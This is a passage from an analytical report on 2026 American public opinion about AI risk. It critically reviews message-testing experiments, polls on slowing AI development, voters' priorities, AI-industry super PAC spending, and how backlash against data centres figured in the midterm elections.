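| How likely are they within ten years? | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
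| How significant would their impact be? | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would their impact be? | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only clearly significant result was that, in February, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms as well. The correction for multiple tests matters here because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, about three would still look significant at the usual threshold by chance.

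The 0.42-point drop in May is the best evidence that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. It just missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in June with a larger sample. But half of the participants in May were British and all of those in June were American, so the June experiment could not have detected an effect on British readers.

A bigger limitation is that the questionnaire itself named the immediate harms and asked people to rate them. If extinction stories make people forget about biased software, a survey question about it will remind them. Asking people to name AI's problems themselves would be a better test. The experiments show fairly well that reading about extinction does not persuade people that present harms are trivial, but they can't show what people would have thought about if nobody had asked. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks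 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments also can't show whether legislators, journalists or donors have been distracted. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, now thinks it was wrong about policy too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to work together. That order dealt with discrimination and privacy as well as more catastrophic dangers. This is one example, but it counts against the view that concern about extinction must crowd out everything else.

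A reader commenting on the same essay noted that the result might not hold in reverse, because stories about present harms could still reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants only headlines about immediate harms, so their data could help test this, but their published analysis focuses on the effects of the extinction headlines.

### Which messages move people to act

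Extinction seems to be a poor subject for campaigners who want people to sign petitions and call their representatives. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

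Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. The messages about children were also the most consistent, whereas a single unpopular message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") lowered the average for mental health.

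This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But some message has to come last in a ranking, even if every message would work. The scores show only that people found other messages more compelling than one about extinction, not how many people the extinction message would mobilise. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That makes it doubtful that the winning theme would bring people out to protest.

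A British trial also asked people to sign a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, summarises the results. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed the petition.

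The index seems to rate each harm against the best performer, so the score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The lab planned eight groups in each country it studied, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that plan, more than 400 people read about each harm, which is enough to detect large differences. The environment ranked first, and the lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, although random assignment leaves less room for a funder's preferences to affect the ranking.

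The essay isn't always a reliable guide to other people's research. It says the Seismic Foundation's polling found that concern about losing control of AI had almost halved in two years, to 36%. But Trippenbach, who works there, and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that concern was steady at around 60%. The essay also contrasts a London protest against extinction risk in February 2026, attended by about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, signed by more than 1,800. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest.

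Still, messages about extinction ranked last in both the American and British studies, even though the studies used different methods. Messages about jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind messages about the environment in the British one. The American study didn't test environmental messages, though, so the two rankings may be more compatible than they look.

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That would help explain the result for extinction, because it is easier to be angry at a company building a data centre next door than at a machine that does not exist yet. But the trial randomly assigned what people read, not how they felt, and people inclined to act may be quicker to anger. In *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, which examined almost 1.3 million posts on X that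 linked to petitions, outrage predicted how widely a petition spread but not how many people signed it.

A message can be popular without being frightening or angry. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment drew agreement from 60%, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created. However, agreeing with a quotation commits people to nothing, and few would object to moral discernment. The institute that published the survey has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws, though the quotations were in the speakers' own words.

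### Did real incidents succeed where warnings had failed?

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. The late July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

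This fits the availability heuristic well, because the break-in gave people an example to think of. But the evidence is thin. Engagious gives no sample size or scores. It doesn't say who paid for the research, although its labels for the two scripts, "pro-safety" and "opposition", suggest a client that favours regulation. The August script also differed in other ways. It openly acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received in July.

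Engagious concludes that a real example was necessary. But the new script also replaced an appeal to authority with a story, and stories may work even when they are invented. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared several accounts of harm from AI, most of them from news reports. The most compelling was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed.

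Changes in public opinion in 2026 count against part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. In November 2025 they saw no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk and thought much of the population might be unable to engage with it. But unprompted awareness of the risk had already grown by then, and it grew further in 2026. Most of the increase since 2022 came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so warnings and ordinary news about AI's progress must have raised many people's awareness without a dramatic incident.

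Their ranking of themes may still be right, because it was about what would make people act. Someone can come to believe that AI might cause extinction and still do nothing, especially if they can't think of anything useful to do. Research in which chatbots tried to persuade people found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most were also the best at getting people to sign petitions or donate. The studies therefore probably seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Warnings about extinction can persuade people that the danger is real, but warnings about jobs, children or the environment seem better at making them want to act on AI.

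Incidents may strengthen both kinds of message, but only if people hear about them. Most participants in Engagious's August sessions had never heard of the break-in, though OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in it three to four weeks earlier.

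## From worry to political priority: what people want done and how much it matters to them

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and follow outside rules, but in mid-2026 very few counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Politicians risk little by ignoring a popular demand if it doesn't affect how people vote.

### What people ask for

Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down in 2023. In August of that year, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a YouGov survey of 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded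 the question differently, and the answer options probably explain much of the range.

| Poll, published September 2026 | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
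| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Which matters more: safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |

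The 86% is less impressive than it looks. The words "even if it slows down AI development" seem meant to present a drawback of the standards, but 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so for most people the slowdown was a benefit. A harder test would mention a drawback they might mind, such as a medical treatment arriving years later.

Politico's pollster gave people a reason to oppose a pause. According to Digi24, respondents chose between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing in order to gain "significant benefits". In that poll, which followed a summer of alarming incidents, 48% supported a pause. In April 2023, YouGov had found that around 60% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. The new wording is a likelier cause of the lower figure than a change in opinion. Someone could also want a pause without agreeing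 that AI is already good enough.

Nationally, 22% answered "don't know", compared with only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters, so people who voted for neither must have given that answer much more often. Many of them presumably did not vote at all, which makes them easier for politicians to ignore.

Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents would not say whether a slowdown was good or bad, but almost all of them chose between safety and staying ahead. People seem more certain of what they value than of which policy would achieve it.

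Support for the strictest measures also depends on the options a poll offers. CBS News reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose "stop", but that option covered only powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate their safety.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, among 1,007 likely voters, required safeguards won all six forced choices between pairs of policies, beating both no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems. The wording helped, because the safeguards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility to users. More usefully, the institute found that a local ban on data centres won 57% when the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but lost when the alternative included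 safeguards. This suggests that some people who tell pollsters they want a ban would probably settle for regulation.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which also campaigns on the issue, found a similar overlap. Nearly three quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe, so at least a third must have supported both.

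The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even among heavy users of AI, 63% said too little. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

Voters agree much less about who should write the rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because support for government, 61% in total, was split among three options.

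### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

The CBS poll found that Americans want AI development to slow down, but that most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, which seems to conflict with slowing down.

One person can hold both views without contradiction. The first compares America's speed with its speed today, and the second compares it with China's. If the United States is well ahead and moving faster than China, it can slow down and still stay ahead. If not, both countries could still agree to slow down together. Some respondents may simply want two incompatible things, and they have no prompt to notice the conflict when a poll asks about each separately.

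When pollsters make people choose, large majorities choose safety. The margin was 73% to 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, which had people rate each aim separately, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said so about competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports.

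But few people would oppose "safe" or "careful" development, and none of these questions asked Americans to accept China being ahead. Politico's poll came closer by asking whether people would let their own country fall behind for the sake of safety. In Canada and Britain, 53% said they would. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians and Britons have less to give up, since neither country leads in AI.

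The CBS result makes it doubtful that Americans would trade their lead in AI for safety, though the Reuters/Ipsos result alone might suggest they would. Together, the polls indicate support for rules that slow American companies somewhat while the country stays ahead, and they are compatible with support for a joint slowdown. They provide little evidence of what voters would want if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones overtook them. Opponents of a slowdown already campaign on that possibility. Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

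### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar trade-off with a method that makes it harder for people to endorse everything. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to compare pairs of invented regulatory proposals and pick one from each. The proposals varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes people's choices.

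Putting safety first rather than innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. If each aim appeared equally often, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This margin is much narrower than 73% to 23%, but the two results are not directly comparable because the proposals' other features also affected people's choices. Prioritizing safety still had roughly four times as large an effect as who was in charge or whether the rules were international.

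"Safety" in this experiment covered more than protection from extinction. The proposals were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and participants read a balanced account of risks and benefits before each topic. The results are therefore better evidence of people's views on regulating AI in general than of their views on stopping superintelligence.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. A joint slowdown would need some kind of international arrangement, and support for international rules was weakest in the two leading AI powers. Chinese participants preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. These results don't show that Americans would reject a treaty with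 China, because no participant considered one. A treaty that visibly slowed a rival might be more popular than international regulation in the abstract.

People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally leaned more towards safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for stronger measures, using a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI down and banning some advanced systems outright. Perceived risk and trust in government predicted support for both. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less inclined to support restrictions. If that is still true, the companies' reputation matters to their regulation. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

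The evidence on trust is inconsistent, though. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. This may be because they asked about regulation of any kind. Someone who trusts a company can still want it to follow some rules, but is less likely to want its products banned. Timing may matter too, because trusting the US government meant trusting Joe Biden's administration in 2023 but one that favoured light regulation by December 2025.

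Political views may affect support for AI regulation more in some countries than in others. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leanings and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. In the later seven-country experiment, however, left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation.

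These correlations don't prove that fear of AI makes people want rules. Dislike of technology companies, for example, could lead someone both to call AI dangerous and to want it banned. Roniger's experiment is better evidence that information about risk can change policy preferences, at least in the short term, because randomly assigned articles about catastrophe increased support for a federal agency.

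### Believing in extinction without making AI a priority

The poll by The Argument asked the same 3,008 voters about extinction risk and about their political priorities, so the two can be compared directly. In the poll, 27% thought extinction from AI likely. Jain reports that 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, and about 4% listed AI without thinking extinction likely.

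| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not think it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were apparently only slightly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. About 7.4% of them did (2 in 27), compared with 5.5% of everyone else (4 in 73).

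Rounding makes even that uncertain. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the 2% in the first cell could be between 1% and 3%. If it was 1%, 3.8% of believers prioritised AI, compared with up to 7.5% of other voters. If it was 3%, 10.9% of believers did, compared with as few as 3.4% of other voters. Believers could therefore have been anywhere from about half to about three times as likely as other voters to prioritise AI.

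Unrounded figures would narrow this range but would not settle the matter, because 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. The two groups differ by 1.9 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 2 points if the poll is treated as a simple random sample. A much safer claim is that at least 89% of believers left AI out of their top two, which holds however the figures were rounded.

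The title of Jain's piece goes too far in saying that these voters believe AI could end humanity and don't care, because the data don't distinguish a voter who ranked AI third from one who never thinks about it.

### Why so few believers make it a priority

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives. They note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This suggests that visible effects change what people want. The finding is about jobs, though, and may not extend to extinction, which people can't see approaching the way they can see a factory automate.

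Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls beforehand did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI works the same way, its low ranking in June is a poor guide to how voters would react to a disaster. But abortion worked better as an election issue because the two parties offered clearly different policies.

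Many voters don't trust either party to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Someone who fears AI but expects nothing useful from either party has little reason to vote on the issue. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The Future of Life Institute found that most Americans want a pause, but most also expect companies to build superhuman AI.

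Another possibility is that many of the 27% do not really believe extinction is likely. Voters who gave that answer on the spur of the moment would have no reason to rank AI differently from anyone else, so if such answers were common, we would expect similar rates in the two groups. We would also expect similar rates if sincere believers felt helpless, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the table.

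People who sincerely believe that AI could cause extinction, and who are hopeful, might still put other issues first. The question did not say when extinction would happen, and a family that can't pay this month's rent may reasonably care more about housing than about extinction it expects in 2060. Respondents could list only two issues, and they might choose the cost of living and health care.

Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations fairly cheaply. They could interview the same people a month later to see how many still think extinction likely, and ask believers when they expect it and whether they think any government could prevent it. If people who expect extinction soon and think a government could prevent it still leave AI out of their top two issues, distance and helplessness can't be the main reasons. I suspect the main reasons are weak belief and competing problems,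 since both are common on every subject pollsters ask about.

### Whether AI has since become a higher priority

The Argument's 6% figure predates the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so it may be out of date. According to an unconfirmed figure from Navigator, an American polling project, the share of people who make AI a priority rose from 7% to 21%. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance could account for only about 3 points of that rise.

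A change in the question could explain more of the rise from 7% to 21%. The two figures are comparable only if both surveys offered the same list and the same number of choices. For the same reason, neither figure can be combined with The Argument's 6% to show a trend. A real tripling would fit Jain's view that priorities can shift quickly once a danger stops being theoretical, but about four in five people would still put other issues first.

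## How voters' concern reaches legislators: elections, lobbying and campaign money

In mid-2026 few voters ranked AI among their most important issues. The midterm elections of 3 November, in which Americans chose a new House of Representatives and part of the Senate, were a chance to see whether that had changed. They also tested political scientists' long-standing claims about when legislators do what the public wants.

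### When legislators follow the public

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed published studies of how public opinion affects policy. He concluded that the effect is substantial, that it is larger on issues the public cares about, and that it stays strong after researchers account for interest groups, parties and elites. But researchers can only study opinions that have been polled, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so legislators may respond less to public opinion on obscure issues. If Burstein is right, legislators will probably do more about AI as voters come to care about it, even if the industry objects.

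*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) gives a much bleaker account, in which ordinary people get what they want mainly when richer people want it too. Gilens and Page took 1,779 poll questions about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and interest groups. Each group's views predicted policy when considered alone. In a model that included all three, the coefficient (how strongly a group's views predict policy if the others' views stay the same) was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people on middle incomes.

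Bashir (2015) argues that the method could not support such a strong conclusion. The views of middle-income and affluent Americans were so similar (a correlation of 0.78, even after a correction for survey error) that the model could not reliably separate their effects. In simulations where he set the true influence of average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at practically zero in over 20% of trials. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did. His criticism weakens the result for interest groups less.

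Even very popular changes often fail. In the same data, changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes with the same level of support among the affluent. On that record, the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans supported in Quinnipiac's September poll have roughly an even chance of becoming law within four years.

Quinnipiac found rich and poor Americans about equally concerned about AI, so they don't obviously want different things. Gilens and Page's result therefore matters mostly because it implies that policy should tend to follow the wishes of organised business, here the AI industry. But AI companies have funded both sides of the argument over regulation, so it is unclear what the industry wants.

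In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several rich countries, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins when the public isn't watching. Legislators then rely on lobbyists for expertise, and voters won't punish a concession they never hear about. Once an issue becomes prominent, a politician can gain votes by opposing business. AI companies should therefore do well in arguments over technical rules for testing advanced models, which few people follow, and badly in arguments over data centres, which people can see and hear from their homes.

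### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with an arm for each party, started in August 2025. It wants light federal regulation of AI that overrides state laws. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Fairshake wanted to make an example of Brown for other politicians.

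AI was bound to be harder to defend this way than cryptocurrency. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was growing faster than many people in either party had expected.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of its donations came from Anthropic. However, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Most of the spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After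 $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Raised (Scripps News) | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
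| Candidates elected to Congress (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker with a lower total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, presumably because the tracker left out state races and other activities. Both totals are modest compared with the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections.

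Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its support also didn't guarantee that candidates would agree with its donors. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely left AI out. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Texas Republican, mentioned "promoting American technology investment" and beating China but not AI directly, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, advertisements by AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly featured promises to fight the Trump administration. The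 Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) describes the AI groups' results there as mixed. Leading the Future spent over $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost after a group funded by Anthropic spent about as much attacking him, while AI groups spent about $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won.

Under Culpepper's theory, an industry that expects voters to dislike its product would keep quiet about it. But Public First also kept quiet about AI, although polls favoured its position. Its strategists may have thought other subjects would win more votes, which would fit AI's low ranking among voters' priorities better than fear of a backlash does.

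### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law. He ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan on a platform that included independent safety testing of advanced models and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%.

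It is hard to tell how much the industry's money affected this result, since far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes Lasher's other advantages. The retiring congressman and the state's governor both endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Israel was also a major subject of the campaign. Being a target may also have helped Bores, who was far from leading the field when Leading the Future singled him out in November 2025.

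The result is even weaker evidence that voters rejected his views on AI. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race.

Leading the Future seems to have lost some of its donors because of its victories. Greg Brockman gave $25 million in 2026, then backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In October, the group's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, distanced himself from it. That same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

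### The retreat from the general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all".

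Leading the Future had a different explanation, which was that money is more effective in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In a safe district the primary also decides who goes to Congress, so the strategy makes sense even for a popular industry. Public First also retreated, even though public opinion was on its side, which is some evidence for this explanation. On the other hand, Leading the Future was supposed to be copying Fairshake, which had made its name in a general election.

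Leading the Future's allies spent heavily on one competitive race in November. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

### What the exit polls measured

The Democrats won their biggest majority in Congress in half a century. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. This seems at first to overturn the earlier finding that hardly anyone bases their vote on AI.

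But the question did not isolate AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, splits the 56% into 23% who answered "crucial" and 33% who answered "major", and describes the question as being about data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". Voters angry about their electricity bills, afraid of extinction or hoping for a construction job could all have given the same answer.

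A separate survey of roughly 100,000 voters reported a result for AI by itself. About a quarter called it a crucial factor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). That is close to NBC's 23% for "crucial", so AI may matter to voters even when data centres aren't mentioned. But after a year of local fights over data centres, many voters were probably thinking of them anyway.

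Voters could also name as many important factors as they liked. In the same survey of 100,000, about nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) quotes an exit poll in which 74% said the same of the war with Iran, which had driven up petrol prices. If these polls reached similar voters, at least 46% of the electorate (56 + 90 − 100) must have named both the cost of living and AI or data centres. More than four fifths of NBC's 56% would therefore have had at least one other major reason for their vote.

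AI looks much less important when voters have to choose among issues. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. The cost of living came first with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy with 39%. The other leading issues were health care, Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration (30%), but not AI. Evidently, many voters who would call AI a major factor if asked about it directly care more about five other issues.

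Opposition to data centres did not often override party loyalty either. CBS found that most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed this too, and still voted mostly Republican.

### Electricity and water, or extinction?

As recently as September 2025 Americans were evenly split on data centres, with 44% in favour, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By the election, 76% of voters in the NBC poll said they would oppose one in their community. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres and sided against the industry in 40 of them. (The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, and counts vary a little between trackers.)

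These local votes are better evidence of what people think than the congressional results, because voters could reject a data centre without choosing a party. But they may exaggerate how strongly the whole country feels, since towns are most likely to hold one when a developer wants to build and residents have organised against it.

Most opponents of data centres seem to have had ordinary local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 American adults, which asked them to explain their opposition in their own words. Damage to the environment came up most often, at 28%, and one respondent feared that a data centre would drain the region's water reserves. Another 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its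 industry. Even if all of that 13% feared extinction, which is unlikely, more than twice as many people cited the environment.

The two kinds of opposition overlap. CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods. Data centres are also the only part of the AI industry that most people get to vote on. But nothing in these polls suggests that fear of extinction was a common reason for opposition.

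Candidates campaigned mostly on data centres as well. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning them between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat after attacking his opponent, Jon Husted, for voting to give data centre developers tax breaks. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt construction and defeated the governor, Greg Abbott.

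A few candidates went further. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election, but he tied it to jobs and affordability. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" even as they warn that their own AI might cause extinction, but this line was at least as much about the very rich as about the risk.

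### How each side read the result

Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He says in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that AI safety's appeal to voters will force politicians in both parties to criticize technology companies in 2028. Shaunna Thomas, who founded the pro-regulation super PAC Guardrails Alliance, attributed the results to a "revolt against data centers" and the Republicans' decision to side with the industry.

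Leading the Future also claimed successes. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said AI regulation needed 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. Some Republicans were less comfortable. Greta Joynes, a lobbyist for technology clients, said AI and data centres had clearly hurt the party and that its promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

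The exit polls give little support to an investment analyst's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, and found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was wrong. Hinojosa and Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those who favoured stricter rules, according to a tally by Fortune. If AI policy had decided these races, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

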